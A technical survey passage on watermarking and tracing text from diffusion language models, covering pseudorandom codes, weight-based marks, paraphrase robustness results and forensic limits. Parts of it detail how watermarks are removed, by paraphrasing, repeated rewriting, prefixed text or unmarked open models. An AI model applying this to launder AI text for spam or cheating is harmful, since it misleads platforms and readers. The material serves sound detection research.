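Inversion does exist for discrete models, but it recovers something different from what a watermark detector would need. He, Han and colleagues (2024), in *DICE*, developed it for editing. Their method starts with a finished text and invents a path from that text to noise:

1. The software draws a set of random tokens to use as noise.
2. Over several steps, it replaces parts of the text with these tokens, following a masking pattern that it also generates itself.
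3. At each step, the model predicts the original text from the damaged version.
4. The software records the residual, which is the difference between the scores that would produce the original tokens and the scores the model gave.

To rebuild the text, the software starts from the damaged version and adds the residuals back to the model's predictions. He et al. tested this on RoBERTa, an older language model that fills in masked words. With the residuals, it reproduced 99.7% of sentences exactly, while ordinary masked generation reproduced none. Giving the residuals less weight allows the text to be edited. In one example, a prompt for positive sentiment turned "It was dull and confusing" into "It was clear and surprising".

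The reconstruction rate is high because the residuals contain whatever correction the model needs to arrive at the right words, so it doesn't show that the software has found the draws that originally produced a sentence. If the software processed the same sentence twice with different random masks, it would get two different records, and both would rebuild the sentence.

A detector that has only the final text could also make such a record, but it would have to invent the path that the record describes. The text doesn't contain the original masks or random numbers, and many combinations of them could have produced the same words. An image detector can retrace the original path because DDIM's steps are deterministic.

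### Pseudorandom codes

The pseudorandom code that Gunn and colleagues used for images was first designed to watermark language models. Christ and Gunn (2024) introduced it in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* so that the model wouldn't have to reuse the same random numbers for every answer and the detector wouldn't have to try many keys. The code gives each answer a new string of bits, called a seed, that follows hidden rules the detector can check with one key.

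To put a seed into text, the software first assigns each token a 0 or a 1. Let p be the model's probability that the next token is a 1, and let x be the seed's bit for that position. The software then draws the token's bit as follows:

- If p is at most 1/2, it writes a 1 with probability 2p when x is 1, and always writes a 0 when x is 0.
- If p is above 1/2, it always writes a 1 when x is 1, and writes a 0 with probability 2(1 − p) when x is 0.

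Suppose p is 0.3. When x is 1, the software writes a 1 60% of the time, and when x is 0 it never does. The average is 30%, as the model intended. The token matches the seed 60% of the time in the first case and always in the second, which makes 80% overall. In general, the chance of a match is

1/2 + the smaller of p and 1 − p

The text is therefore a noisy copy of its seed, and the detector can read it directly. All bits match when p is 0.5, but only 51% match when p is 0.01. A confident language model corrupts the seed just as inversion errors corrupt the signs in an image.

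The rule should also work in any writing order, because each seed bit belongs to a position. It keeps the model's distribution if the software chooses a position first and draws its token only once. Luxembourg and colleagues describe diffusion samplers that work this way. If the software draws first and discards improbable tokens, it reuses the same bit on the next pass, which causes the distortion in the ferry example above. The formal guarantees still need to be extended to diffusion. *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (2025), for example, defines its watermark for models that predict the next token from the preceding ones.

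### Why the code needs so much text

A short text may be too noisy for these hidden rules to work. In the image version, each rule links three positions, and there is roughly one rule per position. If a share m of the bits matches the seed, a rule holds with probability

(1 + (2m − 1)³) / 2

This ignores the few bits that the code flips on purpose. When 80% of bits match, about 61% of the rules hold, and 200 tokens are enough to put a text three standard deviations above chance. When 60% match, only 50.4% of the rules hold, and the detector needs about 140,000 tokens for the same result. A match rate of 60% means that the less likely bit has an average probability of 10%, which is plausible for a model that is confident about most words.

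Short texts also make the rules easier to find. A text with 200 positions has only about 1.3 million possible groups of three, and a computer could test every group against a collection of marked answers. Christ and Gunn therefore let the number of positions per rule grow with the length of the code, which makes the rules harder to find but also easier for noise to break.

Surviving insertions and deletions requires longer text. To survive deletions, Christ and Gunn store each seed bit as the majority value in a block of tokens. For example, a block of 25 tokens with 15 ones and 10 zeros represents a 1. If an editor deletes a few words, the block's edges move slightly, but the majority usually stays the same. Random blocks normally have a small surplus of ones or zeros, so the text still looks random. But the proof requires each block to contain many more tokens than there are blocks, so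 a 1,000-token answer could hold fewer than 32 seed bits. The guarantee also assumes that the text doesn't repeat words too often.

Theorists have since strengthened the codes. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) notes that earlier guarantees cover only edits made without knowing anything about the key. *High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors* (2026) gives the first binary code of this kind that withstands insertions, deletions and substitutions and lets anyone encode without weakening its secrecy. It still calls the theory for such edits "far from satisfactory".

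Christ and Gunn also propose encoding a digital signature of the answer so far, which anyone could verify but only the provider could create. A masked model would have to finish a block before signing it and could embed the signature only in later blocks. This version would therefore suit block-by-block generation but not an answer written all at once.

### A mark in the weights

A watermark in the weights works whatever order the model generates tokens in, but text is harder to mark this way than images. Stable Signature's decoder can change thousands of pixels slightly without anyone noticing, whereas any change to a token changes the text. A text model's weights can therefore mark its output only by making some wordings more likely.

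GaussMark, which Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari published in 2025, does this by adding keyed random noise, ε, to some of the weights. To test a text, the detector computes the gradient g, which is the direction in which those weights would have to move to make the text more probable. It then calculates

ψ = (ε · g) / (σ × |g|)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. For text written without the key, ψ follows a standard bell curve and exceeds 3 about once in 740 texts. Marked text tends to score higher, because the added noise helped to make its wording probable.

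The probability that a diffusion model assigns to a text is hard to compute. An autoregressive model multiplies one probability per token. For a masked diffusion model, one can only estimate a bound, by masking the text in many random ways and averaging the results. In their adaptation for LLaDA, Gloaguen and colleagues instead fed the finished text to the model once and took the probabilities it gave to the tokens already there. This is a rough substitute, because LLaDA learned to predict masked tokens, not visible ones.

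The researchers added GaussMark's noise to one matrix in LLaDA's 28th layer and generated text at temperature 0.7. GaussMark detected fewer texts than the researchers' own averaging scheme at the same perplexity. A better probability estimate might narrow the gap, but it would take more runs of the model. GaussMark's detection was already slow, since each text needs a full forward pass and part of a backward pass through the network, while a green-list detector only hashes tokens.

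GaussMark adds almost no computation to generation. Like Stable Signature, it suits open models because the mark is in the downloaded weights, so users can't remove it just by changing the sampling software.

### Models that start from Gaussian noise

Continuous diffusion language models are the closest text equivalent of image models, because they also start from Gaussian noise. They denoise embeddings, which are lists of numbers, and then turn them into words, often by picking the nearest vocabulary item. Dieleman describes ten such models from 2026. Searches of arXiv found no watermark tested on any of them, and Zhao's June 2026 overview of the field mentions watermarks only for masked models.

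Gaussian Shading stores each bit of its mark in the sign of a noise value, and a simple case shows how that sign might survive in text. Suppose a model chooses between two equally likely tokens whose embeddings are the numbers −1 and +1. A deterministic sampler turns every positive starting value into +1 and every negative one into −1. Starting values of 0.52 and 1.70 both give the +1 token, so the token preserves the starting value's sign but not its size.

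If the model gives the +1 token a probability of 95%, every starting value above about −1.64 produces that token. This includes most negative values, so the token's sign matches the starting value's only 55% of the time. Christ and Gunn's rule gives the same match rate for these probabilities, so Gaussian noise doesn't make the sign easier to recover when the model is confident.

Real embeddings have many numbers per token, so there are far more signs to set. But the model's uncertainty about the text limits how much information about the noise can be recovered from the finished text. In the 200-token example above, the limit would still be 400 bits, however many noise values the model started from.

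#### Retracing the sampler's steps

The detector would need a sampler it can run backwards, and two common features of continuous language models make that difficult. The first is self-conditioning, where the network receives its previous prediction as an extra input at each step. A detector working backwards from the finished text doesn't have the prediction from the earlier, noisier step. Dieleman cites an analysis by Yoo and colleagues that treats self-conditioning as an approximate search for a fixed point, a prediction that the network would return unchanged. If that is right, the detector might be able to find the missing prediction by running the network repeatedly until its output stops changing.

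The other obstacle is fast generation. Dieleman thinks continuous models have returned mainly because developers can train them to replace many small steps with a few large ones. Image inversion works because the network's prediction changes little between small steps, which is no longer a good approximation when the steps are large. The provider could keep the many-step model for detection, but its path might not match the fast model's exactly.

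The image watermark *ROBIN* (2024) places its mark in a partly denoised image instead of the initial noise, so the detector has fewer denoising steps to retrace. The same approach might help with text.

#### Getting from words back to embeddings

A detector receives words and has to convert them to embeddings before it can run the inversion. If every token has one fixed embedding, the detector can look it up. Continuous bitstream diffusion might be the easiest model to test because it represents each token as a string of bits, so each number in the embedding stands for one of two values, much as in the example with −1 and +1.

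Two other models from 2026, Embedded language flows and Latent diffusion language models, use contextual embeddings, where each token's embedding also depends on the words around it. A detector would have to run an encoder over the text to recover these embeddings, and the result might differ from what the sampler produced. Replacing one word would also change the embeddings of its neighbours.

An inserted word would shift every later embedding out of line with the noise it came from. It could also change the noise recovered at earlier positions, because the network processes the whole sequence. Repeating the noise pattern in a short cycle, as Bagchi and colleagues did with Gumbel numbers, would correct only the shift. A mark keyed to neighbouring tokens, like the one Janas and colleagues propose, needs no overall alignment, but it is made through the choice of words, not in the initial noise.

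#### Comparing the text with the noise directly

A text detector may be able to skip inversion. *AudioNoisePrints* (2026), on watermarking synthetic speech, describes earlier findings that a diffusion model's output resembles its own starting noise much more than other random noise. If this also held for text, a detector could compare each token's embedding with the keyed noise for that position. The noise would make tokens more likely when their embeddings point in a similar direction, much like a position-keyed Gumbel watermark. Researchers could test this by generating texts from known noise and measuring how much of the resemblance remains after the model converts its embeddings to words.

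## Does the mark survive editing and rewriting?

Most watermarks for diffusion text survive light editing, but a full rewrite by another language model usually erases them. The averaging scheme of Gloaguen and colleagues stays easy to detect until an editor has changed about 30% of the words in a 300-token answer. After GPT-4o-mini paraphrases a whole answer, the scheme's detector catches 11% to 41% of texts, depending on the model and the questions. DenMark, which puts its signal in the text's meaning, survives paraphrasing much better. No watermark can withstand every attacker, according to a theorem that rests on two assumptions about what the attacker can do.

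### Deleting and replacing words

Gloaguen and colleagues edited LLaDA answers that averaged 275 tokens, marked with δ = 4 and a one-token context. They deleted words at random in one test and replaced them in another. In both, detection at a 1% false-positive rate stayed high until the edits reached about 30% of the text.

As with TANGO, each piece of evidence depends on two tokens, so randomly replacing 30% of the tokens leaves 49% of the expected score. Deleting 30% leaves about 59%, because 70% of the remaining tokens still have their original left neighbour and the shorter text reduces the score by a further factor of √0.7.

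A strong mark can still be detected after losing half its score. If 45% of the tokens in a 275-token answer are green, compared with the 25% expected by chance, the z-score is about 7.7. Replacing 30% of the tokens lowers it to about 3.8, still well above the 2.3 threshold for a 1% false-positive rate. Replacing half of the tokens lowers it to 1.9, so the detector misses the text.

### Why replacements that fit do less damage

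Detection held up significantly better when Gloaguen and colleagues used BERT, an older language model, to choose replacements that fit the surrounding words. They think this is a side effect of averaging.

In the earlier example, the masked left neighbour was probably a but might be b, token x was green only after a, and token y only after b. Suppose a third token, w, is as likely as x and y, and is green after either neighbour. It gets the full bonus of 4, compared with 2.8 for x and 1.2 for y, so the software picks w about 73% of the time. If the neighbour had already been filled in as a, x and w would have received the same bonus, and the software would have picked w about half the time.

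Suppose the neighbour turns out to be a and an editor changes it to b. If the software picked w, the token is still green. Averaging gives larger bonuses to words that stay green beside any of the likely neighbours. The predictive bias does the same for words after which several likely continuations would be green. These bonuses don't help when the replacement is random, because the software gave that word almost no weight when it set them.

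This explanation comes from the watermark's formula. Making the same replacements in text watermarked with an ordinary green list would show how much of the benefit comes from averaging.

### Adding text at the start

Pasting an introduction above an answer can shift DenMark's 25-token units so that the detector compares each unit with the wrong secret directions, even though every marked word is intact.

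*DenMark* reports a test with 25 unrelated tokens added in front of each answer. A detector that assumed the original unit boundaries caught only 2% of LLaDA's texts at a nominal false-positive rate of 1%, barely more than chance. Detection rose to 70% when the detector tried several unit sizes and to 98% when it also tried different starting points, which shows that the added tokens had not removed the mark.

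### After a paraphrase

Paraphrasing changes both the words and their order, so it damages nearly everything a token-based detector counts. Gloaguen and colleagues had GPT-5 mini paraphrase their marked texts and GPT-5 nano translate them into Chinese and back. Both kinds of rewriting made the averaging scheme's mark harder to detect, although detection partly recovered with longer texts.

*DenMark* gives the most detailed comparison, testing its own scheme against four others on the same diffusion models. It used two sets of prompts, ELI5 questions and general instructions from the AlpacaFarm collection. For each scheme, model and prompt set, the test generated 300 marked answers of up to 300 tokens and kept those with at least 150 tokens and little repetition. GPT-4o-mini then rewrote each answer as a whole, with instructions to preserve the meaning, facts and approximate length. The table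 gives detection rates for the rewritten answers at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Model | Prompts | DenMark | Averaging scheme | dgMARK | PatternMark | UMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | ELI5 | 79% | 12% | 36% | 24% | 31% |
| LLaDA-8B | AlpacaFarm | 75% | 29% | 39% | 35% | 51% |
| LLaDA 2.0 mini | ELI5 | 89% | 34% | 37% | 39% | 33% |
| LLaDA 2.0 mini | AlpacaFarm | 73% | 41% | 46% | 41% | 38% |
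| Dream-7B | ELI5 | 82% | 11% | 30% | 28% | 13% |
| Dream-7B | AlpacaFarm | 77% | 15% | 48% | 45% | 27% |

Before the rewrite, all five schemes detected at least 99.8% of LLaDA-8B's ELI5 answers, so these differences don't show up in results on unedited text. A stricter threshold lowers detection further for every scheme. At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, detection on the same rewritten answers falls from 79% to 69% for DenMark and from 12% to 7% for the averaging scheme.

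The kind of rewriting also matters. These are the rates for LLaDA-8B on AlpacaFarm prompts, again at a 1% false-positive rate:

| Watermark | Unedited | Translated and back | Each sentence shortened | Whole text paraphrased | Each sentence expanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenMark | 96% | 93% | 74% | 75% | 71% |
| Averaging scheme | 95% | 72% | 49% | 29% | 18% |
| dgMARK | 98% | 87% | 66% | 39% | 30% |
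| PatternMark | 99% | 82% | 51% | 35% | 29% |
| UMR | 99% | 87% | 66% | 51% | 42% |

Translating the text into Chinese and back did surprisingly little harm to the marks. A faithful translation probably restores many of the original words in a similar order, whereas GPT-4o-mini was told to change the wording as much as possible when it paraphrased. Expanding the text damaged the token-based marks most, perhaps because it adds many unmarked words as well as replacing marked ones.

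### How far to trust the comparison

DenMark's developers chose the tests and tuned the competing schemes, so an independent replication would be valuable. They tried to match the schemes for text quality. Across all models and prompts, perplexity was about 5.8 without a watermark, 8.2 with DenMark or the averaging scheme, 8.6 with dgMARK, 9.3 with UMR and 10.6 with PatternMark. By this measure, DenMark's lead doesn't come from distorting the text more than the other schemes do. However, DenMark makes generation much slower.

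Much of DenMark's lead depends on the encoder it uses to measure meaning. Its developers trained the encoder on nearly 8,000 pairs of short texts and paraphrases so that both texts in a pair would get similar scores. DenMark detected 83% of texts with this encoder and 53% with the version that lacked this training, averaged over two models, two sets of prompts and four kinds of rewriting. A provider would need to check how well the training carries over to other subjects and languages.

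The false-positive rates come only from human-written news, with 10,000 passages for each model, whereas the marked texts were AI answers that GPT-4o-mini had rewritten. Unmarked AI answers rewritten in the same way might score differently from news, and a university or publisher would see many such texts.

The comparison also leaves out TANGO and the fixed green list. The fixed green list scores each token separately, so it might survive a paraphrase better than the averaging scheme.

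Repeated rewriting does even more damage. *Chainwash* (Ameen, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested the averaging scheme at δ = 3 instead of the recommended 4. After other models had rewritten the texts several times, detection fell from 88% to about 5% in the worst case, which is no better than chance at the paper's 5% threshold.

### Is diffusion text worse off than autoregressive text?

Editing happens after the text is finished, so the order in which the model wrote it no longer matters. If a diffusion model and an autoregressive model produce texts of the same length with the same share of green tokens, random token replacement should lower both detection scores by the same proportion. Gloaguen and colleagues use this argument to claim that the two marks are similarly robust, since the detector is the same. Diffusion text would then be easier to strip of its mark only if the mark were weaker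 to begin with.

The mark may well be weaker, at the same text quality, when a diffusion model writes in random order rather than left to right. When Gloaguen and colleagues made LLaDA write from left to right, both the averaging scheme and the ordinary green list gave significantly better detection for a given perplexity than they did in random order. A stronger mark can withstand more editing, but the comparison used unedited text.

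But averaging gives diffusion text an advantage when replacements fit the context, and it isn't clear which effect is larger. A fair test would apply the same edits to diffusion and autoregressive texts of equal length and quality, preferably from models of similar ability. Neither Gloaguen and colleagues nor *DenMark* ran such a test, since both edited only text from diffusion models.

### Why no watermark can stop every attacker

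Better engineering could narrow the gap between light edits and full rewrites, but there is a limit to what it can achieve. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, distinguish between strong and weak watermarks. A strong watermark is one that no attacker with limited computing power can erase without making the output significantly worse. A weak watermark has to survive only a specified set of changes, such as copying and pasting or a limited number of word edits. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions:

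- The attacker can judge whether a new response answers the prompt as well as the marked one does.
- The attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and a long enough series of such changes can lead to almost any other good response.

The result follows from the detector's low false-positive rate. If a detector flags only 1% of the good answers written without the key, it must classify about 99% of all good answers as unmarked. An attacker who can move freely among good answers will therefore almost certainly end up with an unmarked one. This holds for any writing order and wherever the signal is hidden, including in the meaning. Keeping the key and the detector secret doesn't help, and the attacker doesn't need a model as capable as the one that wrote the text.

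The theorem requires the new text to be as good as the old one, but not to mean the same thing. A student who wants to remove the watermark from an essay needs only a different essay that would get the same grade. Someone who has to preserve a particular argument or set of facts has fewer acceptable texts to choose from. The theorem can still apply if "good" includes preserving that content, but the second assumption is then harder to satisfy.

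Zhang and colleagues argue that both assumptions usually hold in practice. Checking an answer is generally easier than writing one, so a model that can write good answers should also be able to recognise them. They expect attackers to find this easier as models improve. A prompt with only one good answer breaks the second assumption, but it also leaves no room for a watermark.

The experiments used an autoregressive model, Llama 2 7B. The average z-score fell from 6.2 to 1.6 for a green-list watermark and from 8.2 to 1.5 for the version with a fixed green list. Both final scores are below the threshold for a 5% false-positive rate. GPT-4 rated the original texts only slightly better than the altered ones.

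It's still unclear how often the theorem's assumptions hold. *DenMark* cites 2025 work by Harel-Canada and colleagues on cases where the attacker judges quality imperfectly or where small changes take a very long time to reach a different kind of answer. The theorem doesn't apply in these cases, but a watermark isn't necessarily secure in them.

### What remains possible

The theorem doesn't rule out weak watermarks, and Zhang and colleagues list several uses for them. A developer could use them to keep AI text out of future training data, since nobody has a particular reason to remove the mark in that case. A provider could trace an exact passage back to its model. A weak mark can also make cheating or mass-produced misinformation less convenient, though it won't stop a determined person.

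For these purposes, the designer has to decide which changes count as ordinary use. The averaging scheme is adequate for long answers that people copy, trim or correct by hand. But many people now ask an AI assistant to polish a draft, without meaning to hide where it came from. If the assistant rewrites the whole text, the averaging scheme may miss most of the marked answers, as it did in the paraphrase test.

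## What can a watermark tell someone looking for misuse?

An investigator who finds a watermark can infer that the text probably came, at least in part, from a model run with a particular key. The watermark doesn't identify the user or show what the text was for or whether it is false. A missing watermark doesn't show that a person wrote the text. The largest gap is open models, because anyone can download and run one without a watermark. Without a watermark, investigators have few other tools, and researchers have barely tested them on diffusion text.

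### What a match shows

Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes a test's result as the likelihood that Claude, the company's language model, wrote part of the text. Claude's watermark contains nothing about the user, their organisation or the conversation, and neither does any other watermark without a payload, whatever order the model writes in.

A watermark match doesn't show whether the model wrote the text or heavily edited it. When Claude translates a journalist's article, it chooses every word of the translation, so the result carries a full watermark even though the reporting is the journalist's. When it only corrects the grammar, it may change too few words to leave a detectable watermark. The detector's score depends on how many words the model chose, which is a poor guide to who is responsible for the content. In some schemes, someone without the key could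 also have forged the watermark.

A missing mark is even weaker evidence. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists several reasons Claude's text may lack a detectable mark: the model may predate watermarking, the passage may be very short, or someone may have paraphrased it or mixed it into other writing. The text could also have come from another company's model, which would use a different key.

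### How often a flag is right

Suppose a platform tests a million texts, of which 2% carry the watermark, with a detector that catches 97% of marked texts at a 1% false-positive rate. It correctly flags 19,400 of the 20,000 marked texts, but it also flags 9,800 of the 980,000 unmarked ones. The share of flags that are right is

19,400 / (19,400 + 9,800) = 66%

so about one flag in three is wrong. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, there are only 980 false flags, and 95% of flags are right.

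The result depends heavily on how common marked text is. The table assumes the detector catches 97% of marked texts at every threshold. The last column is the theoretical false-positive rate at z = 4.

| Share of texts with the mark | Flags that are right at 1% FPR | At 0.1% FPR | At 0.003% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 66% | 95% | 99.8% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 49% | 97% |

In practice, detection might fall to 80% at the 0.1% setting. In the 2% case, 94% of flags would still be correct, but the detector would miss 4,000 marked texts instead of 600. A platform that punishes people based on a flag should usually accept the extra misses.

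Even a correct flag rarely indicates misuse, because most people use language models legitimately. If one in a hundred marked texts belonged to a spam campaign, only 194 of the detector's 29,200 flags, or 0.7%, would be on spam. Lowering the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise that share only to about 1%, since nearly all the remaining flags would be on legitimate AI text. An investigator therefore needs another reason to suspect a group of texts, such as complaints or a burst of new accounts, before a watermark test is much use.

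### Short posts and several keys

Much spam consists of reviews, comments and messages too short for a reliable watermark test. The European Union's code of practice on marking AI content exempts text under 200 tokens from watermarking, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026).

Suppose a green-list watermark makes 40% of a post's tokens green, compared with 25% by chance. Posts of 40 tokens then have an average z-score of 2.2, just below the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate, so the detector misses more than half of them. But an investigator who suspects that one person wrote 50 of these posts can test them together. The combined 2,000 tokens have an expected z-score of 15.5, or about 7.7 if only half of the posts came from the model.

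Pooling works only if the investigator chooses the posts before seeing their scores, since picking the highest scores from a large collection would produce a high total by chance. Near-identical posts also add little, because repeated phrases should count only once. If the investigator instead tests each post separately, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 posts that an honest user wrote.

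Testing several keys raises the false-positive rate in the same way. An investigator who doesn't know which model wrote a text might test it against ten providers' keys. If each test has a false-positive rate of 1%, the chance that an unmarked text fails at least one is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6%

In the example of a million texts, that would mean about 94,000 false flags, and only 17% of all flags would be correct. Setting each test's false-positive rate to 0.1% brings the combined rate back to about 1%, but each detector then needs more text to catch the same share of marked posts.

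### Models that anyone can download

All these calculations assume that the model's operator turned the watermark on. Someone who downloads a diffusion model controls the sampling software and can use a version that adds no watermark. This limit applies to every scheme that acts only during sampling, including the averaging scheme of Gloaguen and colleagues and the two-sided lists of Wu and colleagues. It covers the scheme of Hong and No too, because a user who runs the model also controls the order in which it writes the text.

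Such a model can run on a consumer graphics card. DiffusionGemma has 26 billion parameters and a licence that permits commercial use, and O'Donoghue and Flennerhag's announcement of it doesn't mention a watermark. They report that a compressed version fits in 18 gigabytes of graphics memory and generates more than 700 tokens per second on one such card, the RTX 5090. At that speed, one card could generate about 600,000 posts of 100 tokens in a day.

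A company that hosts an open model for others can add a watermark, but its users may still be able to avoid it. *SOLO* (2026) notes that a vLLM server with watermarking turned on watermarks the response to every request that doesn't opt out.

The alternative is a mark in the weights, such as GaussMark. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, argue that such a mark also has to be durable, meaning that it survives the changes people routinely make to open models. They identify four common kinds:

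- Quantization stores the weights with less precision to save memory.
- Pruning sets some of the weights to zero.
- Merging combines the weights of two or more models.
- Fine-tuning trains the model further, usually for a particular task.

They counted almost 200,000 modified models on the sharing platform Hugging Face, with over 200 million downloads. They tested watermarks only on autoregressive models. Most survived some of these changes, but none survived them all. The people who made the changes may not have meant to remove a watermark, or even known there was one.

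Some weight-based marks are also easy to remove on purpose. One early method adds keyed noise through an extra component, called a bias, in the model's last layer. *OpenMarkX* (2025) points out that many open models have no bias there, so the addition is easy to find and delete. Newer methods change the model's existing weights. *MarkTune* (2025) reports better detection than GaussMark at the same text quality on two open models. *OpenStamp* (2026), which changes the layer that turns the model's internal values into token scores, reports better resistance to paraphrasing and fine-tuning than earlier methods.

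It isn't clear how well these gains would transfer to diffusion models. GaussMark did worse than a sampling watermark on LLaDA. Releasing a marked version also wouldn't add a mark to the copies of LLaDA, Dream and DiffusionGemma that people have already downloaded. Even a durable mark would identify only the model. Anyone can run an open model and produce text with its watermark, so a match wouldn't lead to a company with customer records.

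### Detectors that don't need a watermark

If a text has no watermark, an investigator can still look for statistical patterns typical of AI writing. Some detectors measure how predictable the text is to a reference model, on the theory that AI writing is less surprising than human writing. DetectGPT, from 2023, makes many small changes to a passage and compares the probability a model assigns to the original with the average probability it assigns to the altered versions. A large drop in probability suggests that the model generated the passage. Other detectors are classifiers trained on examples of human and AI text.

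Most of this work concerns autoregressive models. The main comparison with diffusion text is *Can You Detect the Difference?* (Tarım and Onan, 2025), which used 500 abstracts of scientific papers. LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model, and LLaMA 7B, an autoregressive model, each rephrased every abstract and wrote a new one from the title alone, which produced 2,000 AI texts. Perplexity in the table was calculated with GPT-2, an older model. Burstiness here measures how much sentence length varies.

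| Text | Perplexity | Burstiness |
|---|---|---|
| human abstracts | 43.0 | 0.33 |
| LLaDA, rephrasing | 44.6 | 0.25 |
| LLaMA, rephrasing | 18.4 | 0.24 |
| LLaDA, writing from a title | 17.3 | 0.18 |
| LLaMA, writing from a title | 25.3 | 0.31 |

Tarım and Onan conclude that diffusion text closely resembles human text on both measures and that detectors designed for autoregressive models often miss it. The table supports this only for the perplexity of rephrased text. When LLaDA wrote from a title, its text was more predictable than LLaMA's and its sentences were more uniform, so a detector that relied on these measures should have caught it more easily.

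When rephrasing abstracts, LLaDA kept much more of the original human wording than LLaMA did, with a BLEU overlap score of 0.25 compared with 0.04. This may be why its versions looked human. Both models also ran at temperature zero, which makes their output unusually predictable.

Tarım and Onan mention preliminary experiments in which missed detections rose sharply, but they give no figures. In the main study they didn't run any detectors and used the measures in the table as a stand-in.

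Searches of arXiv found no later test of a detector on text from a diffusion language model. *Beyond Global Scalars* (Li, Wang and colleagues, August 2026), a large benchmark, covers 36 ways of disguising AI text, but none of its six generators is a diffusion model. *Can We Trust LLM Detectors?* (Sandhan, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2026) reports that both trained detectors and those based on predictability are brittle on text from unseen models. A diffusion model would be unseen for most existing detectors, so there is reason to expect them to have trouble with its text.

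Some detectors try to identify which model wrote a text. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) collected answers to 799 prompts from each of eight models, all from different families, and trained a classifier on the answers' layout, grammar, vocabulary and meaning. It identified the right model 81% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Accuracy fell to 72% after another model paraphrased the answers, and to 56% when the researchers also removed formatting, punctuation and the first and last words. Telling two Llama models apart was much harder, with accuracies of 61% to 72% when guessing would give 50%.

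None of the eight was a diffusion model. The classifier also has to choose from a fixed list, so it would attribute text by an unlisted model or a person to one of the eight. It is therefore more useful for generating leads than as proof. Geng and Poibeau (2025), in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, recommend treating detector results in general as references rather than decisive evidence, partly because so much text now mixes human and AI writing.

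### The record of how a text was written

The sequence of steps a diffusion model takes to produce a text is another kind of evidence. Each time a masked model adds a token, its confidence in the tokens already in place changes, and these changes differ between models. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Every Step Counts*, use them to work out which model wrote an answer.

Suppose a model has written "left" and "before" and then adds "ferry". Its confidence in "left" rises from 80% to 90%, while its confidence in "before" falls from 70% to 65%. The method records this step as one row of a grid, with a column for each position:

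- "left" gets +2 because confidence in it rose, and "before" gets −2 because confidence in it fell.
- "ferry" gets 10 because its effect was mixed. It would have got 0.5 if no confidence had fallen, or −0.5 if none had risen.
- Positions that are still masked get 0.

Li and colleagues collect many such grids from each candidate model and calculate the mean and variance of every cell. To attribute a new answer, they calculate how probable its grid is under each candidate, treating the cells as independent and normally distributed, and choose the candidate with the highest probability.

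The table gives results for answers of 32 tokens to mathematics and programming questions.

| Models to tell apart | AUROC, maths | AUROC, code | TPR at 1% FPR, maths | TPR at 1% FPR, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA and Dream | over 0.99 | 0.99 | 99.9% | 92.0% |
| two copies fine-tuned with the same settings | 0.82 | 0.65 | 3.8% | 3.7% |
| two stages of one training run | 0.67 | 0.63 | 4.7% | 1.3% |

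The method distinguishes LLaDA from Dream almost perfectly, even though Li and colleagues fine-tuned both on the same data to make the task harder. However, the same bell-curve method applied to the raw confidences also had an AUROC of 0.99 on mathematics, which makes this result less impressive. For closely related models, the results at a 1% false-positive rate are far too weak to support an accusation.

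The bigger obstacle for an investigator is that the method needs the model's confidence at every step. Li and colleagues also tested a version that needs only the tokens in place after each step, and it was less accurate but still worked. Neither version can use the finished text alone, because the text doesn't show the steps.

Normally only the operator has this record, and an operator already knows which model it ran. The method could still help in a dispute between companies. If a service showed its users each step as the text took shape, a developer could collect those steps and check whether the service was secretly running the developer's model.

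### Provider logs and signed metadata

A provider's log can contain the account, the time and the prompt, which a watermark lacks. The prompt may be the most important of these, since a request for 500 hotel reviews by people who never stayed there is direct evidence of purpose.

To find a text in the log, the provider has to store its outputs in a searchable form, such as the full texts or hashes of short overlapping passages, so that a lightly edited copy still matches in many places. A single hash of the whole text wouldn't be enough, because changing one character gives a different hash. A match of 30 consecutive words would rarely happen by chance, but a short phrase like "great product, fast delivery" might appear in thousands of customers' outputs. Paraphrasing defeats a search for exact passages, much as it defeats most watermarks.

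The EU code makes logging optional. PLMJ's *The transparency of AI generated content* explains that the code considers logging more suitable for text than fingerprinting, which reduces content to a short descriptor, but accepts neither as sufficient on its own. A log is useful only while the provider keeps it, and outsiders can see it only if the provider agrees or a court orders it. Keeping every prompt and answer in case one becomes evidence would expose many innocent users if the records leaked.

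Signed metadata is a label attached to a file. Under the EU code, it records whether AI generated or altered the content, with a digital signature and a time stamp that reveal tampering. The media standards body IPTC (2026) says only C2PA, an open standard for recording where content came from, currently meets these criteria. A valid signature is stronger evidence than a watermark score because it doesn't depend on a statistical threshold, and it works even for a ten-word file.

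But the label is stored in the file, so copying the words into a web form removes it. Saving the file in another format or taking a screenshot can also remove it. Metadata may help with a forged report sent as a PDF, but it is almost useless for reviews and comments. It also raises privacy questions. In comments on a draft of the code, the human rights group WITNESS (2026) warned that experts disagree about what counts as personal data in signed metadata and that, without clearer guidance, companies would handle it inconsistently.

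### Two spam campaigns

Two hypothetical campaigns each post 3,000 fake product reviews from 200 accounts. The first uses a diffusion model on the servers of a provider that watermarks the model's output and keeps logs. The second uses an open diffusion model on the spammer's computer.

| Evidence | Hosted model | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| watermark | yes, if the investigator pools the reviews | none, unless the weights contain one that has survived |
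| provider's log | account, prompts and times | none |
| signed metadata | lost when the spammer pastes the text | none |
| record of decoding steps | only if the provider saved it | only on the spammer's computer, if at all |
| detectors based on style | possible, but untested on diffusion text | possible, but untested on diffusion text |
| the shopping site's own records | yes | yes |

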